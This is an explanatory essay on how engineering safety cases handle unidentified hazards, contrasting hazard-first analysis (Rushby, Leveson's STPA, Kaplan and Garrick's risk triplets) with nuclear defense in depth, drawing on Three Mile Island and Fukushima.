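# Arguing that a system is safe through generic defenses when not all its hazards are known

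## What a safety argument says about hazards nobody has listed

Engineers usually argue that a system is safe by listing the ways it could do harm and showing that they have each one under control. The method's weak point is that nobody can prove the list is complete. One response is to rely on generic defenses, which should prevent or limit harm whatever the hazard or its cause. Examples include successive barriers, monitoring, a fast emergency response and the ability to withdraw a faulty product. People who work on nuclear plants, buildings, hospitals, software and, more recently, advanced AI systems disagree about how far a safety argument can rely on such defenses.

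### A small safety case

The argument is usually presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Under older rules, operators complied with detailed codes written by a regulator, whereas a safety case requires the operator to make the argument. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby explains that this approach is attractive because codes grow out of past accidents and do little to anticipate new ways of going wrong.

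Rushby works through a small example. The top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument for this claim addresses three hazards separately, labeled H1, H2 and H3. The designers have eliminated H1, and the evidence is a formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. H2 has a probability below one in a million per year and H3 below one in a thousand. The evidence for both figures is a fault-tree analysis, which calculates how often component failures would combine to produce the hazard.

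All three claims could be true and the system could still be dangerous. The top claim follows only if H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, a premise called the completeness claim. Suppose there is also an H4 that occurs on average once a century. In any year, it is about ten times as likely as the other hazards together, yet the proof about H1 and the fault trees are still correct. Rushby also notes that the example treats the hazards as independent and ignores combinations of them, so a list can include every individual hazard and still miss two of them occurring at once.

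Practitioners differ in how they handle the claim that all hazards have been identified. Rushby took the example from a guide to Goal Structuring Notation, a method of drawing safety cases as diagrams. The original diagram treats the claim as an assumption, which the current version of the guide, the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Rushby's version requires a description of the hazard analysis and an explanation of why the method should find every hazard. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, calls the claim a "side claim" and also requires evidence for it. If the evidence is missing, the unsupported claim stays visible as a reminder of the gap. Engineers who follow *DesCert* (2022), a scheme for certifying software, start by listing the hazards and arguing that the list is exhaustive.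 For autonomous systems, *Identifying hazards*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, accepts that proof is impossible and asks for "sufficient confidence" instead.

It is unclear how a reviewer could gain that confidence, since nothing in the written argument shows that an item is missing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that omissions are harder to find than faults in what the argument includes. In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) imagine a safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile. Nobody has the specification, and although the managers know this, nobody follows it up. Meanwhile, a junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too much to do,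 but isn't sure that this counts as a safety matter and keeps quiet. Better record-keeping would have caught the missing specification, but not a danger that nobody in the room had thought of. Leong and colleagues find that existing hazard analysis techniques tend to ignore dangers of that kind.

### Losses, hazards, causes and scenarios

How serious the gap is depends on what the list contains. Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish four things that are often confused in ordinary speech in the *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. A loss involves something that people with a stake in the system value, such as lives, property or secret information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A cause is whatever brings about that state, such as an engine failure or a distracted operator. A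 scenario describes how causes produce the hazard and lead to the loss.

In the nuclear example, deaths in a nearby city are the loss and the release of radioactive material is the hazard. The wind also affects whether people die, but engineers cannot control it. If the people responsible decide that the release is itself an outcome to prevent, it becomes a loss, and the hazard becomes an earlier condition inside the plant, such as an overheated reactor core.

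Leveson and Thomas recommend a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, that doesn't mention their causes. The hazard "aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation" covers a broken radio, a confused controller and a software bug, as well as causes nobody has thought of. A claim of completeness therefore means both that the list leaves out no important system state and that the analysts have found every route into the listed states. The second claim is much harder to establish, and specialists are still working on it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists a way to review scenarios for completeness and find gaps as one of the goals of a new procedure.

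A hazard list gets closer to completeness as it gets vaguer, but past some point engineers can no longer use it to decide what to build. A list with the single entry "the system is in an unsafe state" is complete but useless. Leveson and Thomas forbid the word "unsafe" in a hazard for this reason, and report that analysts who wrote such entries went on to miss important cases.

### A line in the list for everything else

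Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the unlisted a formal place. They define risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩ of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick do not define risk as probability times damage, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance could then count as the same risk. They use "hazard" to mean a source of danger, an older usage than Leveson and Thomas's. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner.

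Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants, objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, and that they worried about exactly the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They add one more entry, s_{N+1}, for every scenario not otherwise on the list, which makes the set logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick but call it "a little bit more than a trick" because it turns a rhetorical question into the question of what probability to assign to that entry.

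They find the number with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let φ be the frequency of the "other" scenarios and E the record of operation so far. Then

p(φ | E) = p(φ) · p(E | φ) / p(E)

The record always shows zero events from unlisted hazards, since analysts would have moved any that occurred onto the main list. The strength of this evidence depends on the rate being considered. If the events arrive at random at a steady rate φ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Suppose there have been a thousand reactor-years without a surprise. At one surprise per hundred reactor-years, the chance of this record is about 1 in 22,000, so experience nearly rules out that rate. At one per ten thousand reactor-years, the kind of low rate people argue about for catastrophes, the chance is about 90 percent, so the record barely changes anyone's prior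 opinion.

A deeper problem is that the "other" category can be empty even when unforeseen accidents keep happening. If an industry suffers a new kind of accident every ten years and analysts add each one to the list, the category is empty again after every addition. The rate of these additions would be better evidence than the empty category, but Kaplan and Garrick don't use it. They also don't offer a way to estimate x_{N+1}, the damage from scenarios nobody has imagined.

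Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, defined risk as the complete set of triplets, or at least a set that includes all the important scenarios. Two decades later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Much of what Garrick finds missing is already known, such as sabotage, contaminated land, or trouble at several reactors on one site, and analysts leave it out because regulations do not require it. But Garrick also wants analysts to model recovery as carefully as they model damage to the core, so that operators know where they can still cut an accident short. Modeling recovery addresses unlisted hazards by helping operators during an accident, while a probability for the "other" line only helps someone decide whether to build the plant.

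### How much a defense can leave open

Generic defenses differ in how much designers must know in advance. Some work against a known hazard, whatever its cause. Others work whatever the hazard, as long as the designers know which loss they want to prevent. A few work even when nobody has foreseen the kind of loss.

Lifeboats are a modest example of a generic defense. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that people can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a ship's sinking. Lifeboats work equally well after a collision or an explosion, provided the ship sinks slowly enough for the crew to launch them. But they are designed for a specific hazard, a sinking ship, and a specific loss, people drowning, so they don't help with an outbreak of disease on board.

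A reactor containment, the strong sealed building around a nuclear reactor, depends less on knowing what might cause an accident. Its designers need to know the loss they are trying to prevent, which is the release of radioactive material outside. The building is a barrier to that release whether the trouble began with a broken pipe, an operator's mistake or a reactor state nobody had listed. It no longer protects if the pressure inside exceeds what the walls can bear or the material gets around them.

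Rollback, which means withdrawing a software release and restoring an earlier version, can be used even when nobody knows what kind of loss to expect. A hospital whose new software starts behaving strangely can go back to last month's version before anyone has worked out whether the danger is wrong doses, lost records or something nobody had thought of. Developers of AI models also rely on rollback. It works only if somebody notices the trouble, the new version is the source of it, and the old version was tolerably safe. It also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a leak of patient records.

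The lifeboat example is also useful because Leveson, a leading advocate of starting from hazards, chose it. The *STPA Handbook* has a standard form for such measures: if the hazard occurs, the system must prevent or reduce the loss. For instance, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding. The rule doesn't specify what caused the hazard, so Leveson could accept a defender of generic defenses' claim that nobody can foresee every cause. They disagree about whether a list of ten hazardous system states can leave out one that matters. Long experience with ships makes such an omission unlikely. Rushby's worry about new ways of going wrong grows as systems become less like their predecessors, and a missing hazard is much more plausible in those systems.

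### Supplement or substitute

People who recommend generic defenses may want them either to supplement the hazard list or to replace it. In Rushby's example, an engineer might keep the claims about H1, H2 and H3 and add a claim that the defenses will keep harm from anything else within tolerable bounds. The defenses would then limit the risk from unlisted hazards, which Kaplan and Garrick's extra line only measures. Or the engineer might delete the claims about the three hazards and rest the top claim on the defenses alone.

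A generic defense has to meet a far higher standard when it replaces hazard analysis than when it supplements it. Suppose a defense stops nine dangerous events in ten. If hazard analysis has been thorough enough that an unlisted event arises only once a century, the defense lets one through every thousand years. Without the analysis, dangerous events might arise once a year, and the same defense would let one through every ten years. A defense's good record as a supplement is therefore poor evidence that it can replace the analysis. Equally, a defense that could never support the whole safety argument may still be well worth having. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and would rather remove the hazard, but they still want protection such as lifeboats.

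The main positions differ over which of these uses to accept and what else the argument needs. On the hazard-first view, a safety argument must start from identified hazards and show how the system controls each one. *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, is a typical statement of this view. Supporters of defense in depth, a principle long used in nuclear power, arrange successive protections so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to a loss, whatever started the accident. Resilience engineers focus on a system's capacity to adjust to disturbances, including unforeseen ones. Analysts of deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or the right model, look for defenses that do tolerably well across many possible futures. Many software operators and AI developers release a system to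 a small group first, watch it, and widen or withdraw access according to what they see. Another group keeps the hazard analysis and adds barriers for whatever it misses. Advocates of eliminative argumentation treat the possibility that the list is incomplete as a defeater, a stated reason to doubt the case, which the engineers must either remove or openly record as a doubt they accept.

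## The view that hazards must be identified first

Engineers who insist on identifying hazards first don't claim to foresee every accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that accidents have too many causes to list, but reports in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that even the most complex system seldom has more than a dozen hazards at the highest level. For nuclear weapons, the US Department of Defense names four: an accident that produces a nuclear yield, unauthorized arming or launch, inadvertent arming or launch, and inadequate security.

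Once engineers have identified a hazard, they turn it into a constraint that the system must satisfy, whatever might cause the hazard. Leveson prefers this to searching for parts that might fail, because many accidents involve no failed part. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors gave a false signal when its legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. Dulac and colleagues conclude that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents by analyzing a system's hazards.

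### From losses to scenarios

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with losses and works down to causes. The *STPA Handbook* includes a worked example on an airliner's wheel brakes.

The losses include death, injury and damage to the aircraft. One hazard that could lead to them is an aircraft on the ground coming too close to other objects. The analysts divide this into narrower hazards, such as slowing down too little after landing. They then reverse the wording of that hazard to get the constraint that the aircraft must be slowing at a set rate or faster within a set number of seconds of touchdown.

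Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what. The pilots are at the top, above an electronic brake controller that can brake automatically on landing, and the hydraulics and wheels are at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram, and feedback such as wheel speed runs up. Each controller relies on a process model, a picture of the state of whatever it controls, which is held in the pilots' heads or in the brake controller's software.

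The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are cases where giving or not giving a command would lead to a hazard. A command can be missing when the system needs it, given when it is dangerous, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. In the example, the controller might fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, brake too late, or stop braking too early.

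Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller might fail to brake because the wheel-speed signal briefly dropped to zero while the anti-skid function was working, so its process model wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped. Or the model might show the aircraft as still in the air because no touchdown signal has arrived, which could happen if the wheels slide on a wet runway, a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals, or a sensor fails. The analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect, for instance because someone had already switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the controller.

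A similar problem caused a real accident in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. The designers could have required the aircraft to be able to slow down even when the touchdown signal is missing, and they could have met that requirement without ever thinking of a crosswind. The main strength of the hazard-first view is that it lets designers guard against a hazard without foreseeing every cause.

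Leveson reports in the handbook that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. The handbook's source for these results is a series of workshops devoted to the method. Even if the results are right, they show that STPA misses less than the older techniques but don't show how much it misses.

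### Where an omission can still enter

An omission does the most damage at the start, when people with a stake in the system choose which losses to consider, because every later step of the analysis depends on that list. Leveson describes a mission to an icy moon for which one listed loss was a later mission mistaking microbes from Earth for native life. A less imaginative group could easily have left that out, and the analysts would then have had no reason to look for ways it could happen.

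The list of hazards also depends on judgment. Leveson writes that "no tools exist for identifying hazards" and that the task takes expertise in the field. Analysts who study an automatic door on its own will notice that it could close on someone. But they need to know that the door is going into a building to notice that it could trap people in a fire, and that it is going into a train to notice that it could open between stations.

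The control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but analysts can still overlook circumstances in which a command could be unsafe. In another of Leveson's examples, a controller cuts the power to dangerous equipment when someone opens its door. A rule that the power must be off "when the door is open" doesn't cover the case in which the controller has no reading of the door's position.

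Scenarios are the easiest to miss, and the handbook's list of reasons for a missing touchdown signal ends with "Etc." Missing a scenario often does less harm than missing a hazard, which leaves the hazard with no constraint, because the existing constraint still applies to the scenario. If analysts using STPA find an unsafe command that leads to no listed hazard, they should consider adding a hazard, but this check only finds hazards that commands in the diagram could cause.

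### Rushby's standard for a justified belief

In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) asks how thorough the search for hazards must be before anyone can rely on it, and begins with an old puzzle about knowledge. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. Similarly, a safety argument might reach a true conclusion only because the danger it overlooked hasn't arisen.

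Rushby's remedy is to require an indefeasible justification, meaning that the engineers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their verdict. Rushby (2020) acknowledges in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that this would take omniscience, so the practical aim is a well-justified belief. Neither the engineers nor independent reviewers should be able to imagine any evidence that would overturn the argument. The reviewers actively look for defeaters, and the safety case records their challenges and the replies.

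Rushby rejects the weaker standard that the evidence need only suggest the system is safe. An argument that meets only this standard has a gap. If the engineers know what is missing, they should add it, and if they don't know, they can't judge how much it matters. The same objection applies to the argument that generic defenses will probably catch whatever the analysis missed, since nobody knows how much it missed.

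A formula shows why Rushby thinks experience can't take the place of analysis. Let p be the probability that a design has no serious fault, where a fault includes a false assumption about the world. Let f be the chance that a faulty design fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then

P(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

If f is one in a million, a faulty design would almost certainly fail at least once in the more than 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 family had made when Rushby wrote. The second term is then practically zero, so the chance of a clean record is about p. But the same faulty design would have a 99.9 percent chance of getting through a thousand test flights without a failure. That many test flights therefore give very little evidence about whether the design is sound, so most of the confidence has to come from analysis.

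If p, the probability that a certified aircraft type has no serious fault, is 0.9, about one in ten types will have such a fault. Rushby therefore suggests supplementing analysis with experience in service. Regulators would need enough confidence only for the first months with a small fleet, and could then use that experience to justify the next period with a larger one.

### Systems that engineers cannot predict

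Rushby's standard assumes that engineers can predict how the system will behave in the world. This is realistic for traditional aircraft, partly because regulators insist on predictability. Designers may use as many as 30 separate control laws, the rules that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, because regulators consider a single self-adjusting law too unpredictable. The assumption does not hold for a self-driving car, because its vision system comes from machine learning and nobody can be sure what other road users will do.

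For such systems, Rushby would still require engineers to overlook nothing but would accept weaker evidence for individual claims. Much of the evidence would come from monitoring the system while it runs. One design combines a sophisticated main controller with a crude backup that engineers can prove safe. A monitor switches to the backup when the system nears the edge of the region where the backup works. If the main controller fails once in a thousand demands and there is a one in a hundred chance that the monitor is faulty, the two together allow a dangerous failure at most once in 100,000 demands. This figure applies only to the property that the monitor checks.

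Sometimes nobody can check the property that matters. For example, no independent monitor can confirm that a car's vision system has understood the road. Rushby suggests using a map to predict landmarks, such as a gas station on the left, and checking that the vision system reports them. A correct report shows that the system is working to some extent, but not that it will notice a child in the road. In other cases there may be no safe backup. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots. The pilot at the controls misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing everyone on board. Rushby notes that no procedure could have guaranteed safety without airspeed data.

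Rushby concedes that safety cases for autonomous systems in unpredictable environments can't be watertight, and suggests that matching human drivers may be a reasonable goal for self-driving cars. He still holds that engineers must try to think of everything, because faults may lie in whatever they overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) keep justified confidence as the goal of their method, Assurance 2.0, which allows some remaining doubts if the engineers have examined and knowingly accepted them.

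### Why a defense needs a threat

Leveson's and Rushby's examples support a more general objection to using generic defenses instead of hazard analysis, which is that every defense is designed using assumptions about what it defends against.

A monitor checks only the conditions its designers specify. Rushby describes one for an aircraft's fuel system that checks whether the fuel is balanced between the wings, keeps the center of gravity in the right place, avoids straining the structure and is sufficient for the engines. The designers had to recognize each of these dangers before they could write the checks. The monitor would not detect contaminated fuel, which none of these checks cover.

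Engineers have to design a barrier for a particular hazard, and it may be harmful in other situations. Locked train doors stop passengers from falling out between stations but trap them if the carriage catches fire. Engineers who thought only about falls would make the locks as strong as possible. Defenses can also add hazards, and redundant equipment has caused accidents. The collision avoidance system on airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close, could direct them into the ground. In 2002, conflicting instructions from this system and a ground controller contributed to a collision over Überlingen in Germany.

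People who respond to emergencies have to know what counts as one. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the pilots see a warning that the brake controller is faulty but leave the controller on because their procedures don't tell them to turn it off.

These examples show that every defense relies on assumptions, but some assume much less than a list of hazards does. Rushby's own work contains a partial counterexample, a monitor that doesn't require anyone to specify dangers in advance. Engineers can record the states that a system passes through during normal operation, and the monitor can then raise an alarm whenever the system enters an unfamiliar one. However, unfamiliar states are often harmless, and a dangerous state may be in the record because nothing went wrong at the time. The monitor also can't detect changes in anything the engineers didn't measure, and someone still has to decide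 how to respond to an alarm. Such a monitor is therefore more useful alongside a hazard analysis than in place of one.

### How the view justifies its own list

Defenders of the hazard-first view also have to explain why anyone should believe their list is complete. Leveson writes that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, "only a set that the system stakeholders agree is important to avoid." She adds that identifying hazards is usually not difficult, and that most mistakes happen in the later steps. But stakeholders can agree on a list and all have missed the same hazard. For instance, none of the four hazards for nuclear weapons covers an accident in which a weapon's conventional explosives scatter radioactive material without a nuclear yield. Other rules may deal with that danger, but agreement on the four hazards doesn't show whether they do.

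Rushby wants evidence for the completeness claim, including how carefully the analysts worked and how well their method has done before. A good record is persuasive for a new airliner that resembles earlier ones, but much less so for a new kind of system. Supporters of generic defenses also offer past performance as evidence, so neither side has an obvious advantage on this point. Rushby also sees no way to measure how close a particular case comes to being indefeasible.

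The dispute therefore depends heavily on how predictable a system is. A post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about failures in complex systems, contrasts Leveson with resilience engineers, who believe that every design is incomplete and that operators will always have to fill the gaps. A comment below it quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson writes that, because engineers know the design of the systems they build, "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", meaning behavior that arises when the parts interact. Yet in the handbook, Leveson warns that software has made it much harder to anticipate everything a system might do before people start using it. STPA is meant to make this easier by analyzing interactions as well as failures. It is most likely to succeed with something like an aircraft brake, which has one job and a design that engineers can inspect. With a machine-learned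 system that people use for many purposes, engineers can't predict the behavior from the design, and the people choosing which losses to prevent may not know all the ways others will use it.

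## The view that barriers should not depend on foreseeing the accident

Nuclear engineers analyze hazards too, but since the 1950s they have also relied on defense in depth in case the analysis is wrong. The name comes from the military practice of holding several lines instead of a single strong one. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) explain the idea with a ship in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history they compiled for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort the builders put into the single engine. Using engines of different types makes a total loss of power even less likely.

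### Asking what happens if a layer fails

A typical water-cooled reactor has four barriers between its radioactive material and the public. The ceramic fuel retains most of the material, and sealed metal tubes, called cladding, surround the fuel. A steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building encloses all of this. An accident that overheats the fuel can threaten all four barriers, so the barriers themselves need protection. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of such protection, each of which takes over if the one before it fails.

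| Level | What has already gone wrong | What should happen now | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The plant runs normally | Cautious design, good construction, a suitable site |
| 2 | Something has departed from normal | Staff or automatic systems notice and correct it | Control systems, monitoring, inspection |
| 3 | An accident that the designers planned for has begun | The core stays cool and undamaged | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
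| 4 | The safety systems have failed, or the accident is worse than planned | Staff limit the damage and protect the containment | Accident management with whatever equipment works |
| 5 | A lot of radioactive material has escaped | People receive as little radiation as possible | Sheltering, evacuation, control of food |

A nuclear reactor has several successive defenses against a crack in a cooling pipe. Engineers choose tough steel and inspect the welds to prevent cracks. If one forms anyway, instruments detect the leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. If the pipe breaks before they can, emergency pumps replace the lost water. If the pumps fail too, the staff look for another source of water and try to protect the containment, so that it can hold whatever escapes from the fuel. If the containment leaks, the authorities ask people to shelter or leave. This is easier when few people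 live nearby, and American regulators have treated remote sites and emergency plans as parts of the same last line of protection.

The levels differ in how much the designers must foresee. For level 3, they choose a set of accidents to plan for, called the design basis, and make the emergency systems able to handle them. Each of these accidents represents a group with similar effects, but an accident unlike any of them could overwhelm the equipment. Level 4 depends much less on foresight, and level 5 hardly at all, because an evacuation works the same way whatever melted the fuel, provided there is enough warning.

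The early advocates wanted barriers in addition to a hazard list. Drouin and colleagues trace the idea to a 1956 letter by W. F. Libby, acting chairman of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. The first of Libby's three elements of safety was "recognizing all possible accidents" that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material. The other two were making such accidents improbable and protecting the public if one happened anyway. Specialists still need a list to check a plant's defenses. The method in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) starts from a specified set of challenges to the plant's safety functions and the mechanisms that could cause them.

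Sometimes engineers can't add another layer. If the steel vessel around a reactor's core suddenly burst, no independent layer could reliably deal with the result, so the public's safety depends mainly on preventing the burst. The IAEA group accepts this and recommends extra precautions instead, such as better materials, regular inspection and larger safety margins.

### Why a low probability does not remove a barrier

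People who defend this approach have given much the same reason for it since the 1950s. In 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote that designers assume improbable accidents could occur and provide equipment to limit the consequences. The commission's staff testified that year that even excellent design and quality checks "must be acknowledged to be imperfect". A task force that studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted, argued that "there is a limit to the effectiveness of any level of prevention" because systems and operators can interact in unanticipated ways and several pieces of equipment can share an undetected flaw.

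The clearest statement of this view is in NUREG/CR-1250 (1980), the report of the NRC's special inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. The investigators explain that safety standards call for backup equipment and wide margins between design and operating conditions because "no body of knowledge can ever be complete enough" to reduce uncertainty and risk to zero. This argument would apply even if nobody could name an accident that the analysts had missed.

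A simple calculation shows why a low estimate is not a good reason to leave out the containment. Suppose analysts put the chance of a core melt at one in a million per year. Suppose there is also one chance in a hundred that they have missed something important, in which case the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is eleven times the analysts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysts are wrong. More work on the accidents they have listed would barely reduce it. A containment that holds in 99 melts out of 100 would reduce it a hundredfold, if the containment is as likely to hold in the accidents the analysts missed as in the ones they listed. When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, additional views by individual commissioners included a target that the containment should fail in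 fewer than one in a hundred severe accidents.

The same reasoning applies to emergency plans. The IAEA group writes that even if the earlier levels look likely to work, it would be "inconsistent with defence in depth" to dismiss plans for the surrounding area. An evacuation plan is there in case the risk analysis is wrong, and the low estimate that makes the plan seem unnecessary comes from that same analysis. Specialists call this position structuralist, as opposed to the rationalist view that risk estimates should decide how much protection a plant needs.

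The IAEA group also argues for defense in depth on the grounds that engineers can test each level separately. If three independent levels each fail once in a hundred demands, all three fail together once in a million. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in a hundred by testing, but not one in a million. Rushby found the same difficulty with test flights. Defense in depth therefore lets engineers check three claims instead of relying on one they can't check. It also requires the levels to be independent, which is much harder to check.

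None of these arguments shows how much defense is enough. Knowledge is as incomplete for a plant with ten barriers as for one with three, so an engineer can't use that premise to decide when to stop adding them. Drouin and colleagues reviewed some sixty years of documents and found "almost no guidance" on how to judge whether defense in depth is adequate. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona count the working ways to carry out each safety function, such as cooling the core. If N are necessary, the plant normally keeps N + 2 available and treats N + 1 as the minimum acceptable. With exactly N, the function still works, but the plant has no defense in depth, and staff must finish the work that reduced the count as quickly as possible. Staff can make this count without listing accidents, but the spares help only if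 they would survive whatever disabled the others.

Supporters of defense in depth also put prevention first. A study group wrote in 1969 that the greatest emphasis should be on designing and running the plant so that it behaves predictably. The IAEA group agrees, because a plant is harder to predict and control once it has left normal conditions. The group also doesn't accept accident management as an excuse for poor design. In the nuclear industry, the later barriers therefore supplement hazard analysis, and the evidence for them comes from plants that already have extensive preventive measures.

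### Three Mile Island and procedures based on symptoms

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical faults started the accident of March 28, 1979, and that human errors made it much worse. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because an instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The fuel overheated, and part of the core melted.

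The operators' written procedures didn't help them enough. The commission's staff studied 70 of the procedures, and the copy held by the NRC includes emergency procedures with titles such as "Pressurizer System Failure" and "Loss of Reactor Coolant / Reactor Coolant System Pressure". Each title names an event, so the operators had to work out what was happening before they could choose the right procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, notes that even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures gave little help if the equipment they relied on was broken or unavailable.

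The industry responded by starting from symptoms, such as pressure, temperature and water level. For example, operators can compare the temperature of the cooling water with its boiling point at the current pressure. If the gap is closing, the water may soon boil and leave the fuel uncovered, so they need to restore cooling. They can do this before they know whether the cause is a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or something nobody has thought of.

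The symptoms show whether the plant is still carrying out its critical safety functions, which must continue for the public to be safe. The IAEA group lists these as controlling the reactor's power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. The operators check these functions, and if one is in danger, they try to restore it by any means available. In the NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983), a letter of December 1982 to every reactor operator, the staff called for "function oriented" emergency procedures. They also required a safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings concisely in the control room. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, each plant had to submit a package showing how it would upgrade its procedures.

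Procedures of this kind don't depend on what started the accident, and they can still help when several things fail at once. They assume that someone has chosen the right functions to protect, that the instruments are accurate, that some equipment still works and that the operators have time to use it. The NRC staff's example of display design begins with a review of rare events, particularly those that add a lot to the risk or that operators might misdiagnose. A list of events therefore still influences what the operators see, but they don't have to match the accident to an entry on it. Losing the instruments is a more serious problem. At Fukushima in 2011, flooding cut the power to many of them, and for a time operators at two of the reactors couldn't read basic quantities such as the water level.

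Three Mile Island is better evidence for the containment than for the procedures that followed. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission, pointed out in *Supplemental Views*, which accompanied its report, that radiation doses outside the plant were small. He also cited staff calculations, which are weaker evidence than the outcome, that the containment would have survived a complete meltdown. During the accident, the overheated cladding reacted with steam and produced a lot of hydrogen, which can burn or explode. The NRC's task force noted that designers had foreseen this possibility but left it out of the design basis because the safety systems were there to prevent it. The containment held anyway, so it protected people in an accident that its designers hadn't planned for.

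The procedures have a longer but less informative record. American plants have used them for about four decades, or roughly 4,000 reactor-years, without another core melt. By Kaplan and Garrick's method for interpreting a clean record, this would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the rate were one melt per thousand reactor-years, but about two-thirds of the time if it were one per ten thousand. The record is too short to tell whether the risk is lower than that. Plants also improved their equipment and training over the same period, so it is unclear from the record how much the new procedures contributed.

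### Fukushima and portable equipment

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, so one event defeated several defenses at once. Without power, the staff couldn't keep the fuel cool, and three reactor cores melted. The containments, which were much smaller than the one at Three Mile Island, leaked. An international workshop two years later concluded that defense in depth had worked well, but that rare events with severe consequences could breach all its layers.

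American regulators responded by asking what a plant should do if it lost its power and cooling, whatever the reason. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued order EA-12-049, and that August the industry published a guide to complying with it. The industry calls its approach FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". According to NS Energy, plants must assume that every reactor on the site has lost all alternating-current power and access to its ultimate heat sink, the river, sea or other body that finally absorbs the heat. They must also assume that neither will come back. Nuclear Engineering International describes three phases:

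1. The staff first use equipment already installed in the plant. Pumps driven by steam turbines are one example, since they don't need alternating current.
2. They then connect portable pumps, generators and supplies kept on the site.
3. Finally, they bring in equipment and supplies from elsewhere, which must be able to keep the plant safe indefinitely.

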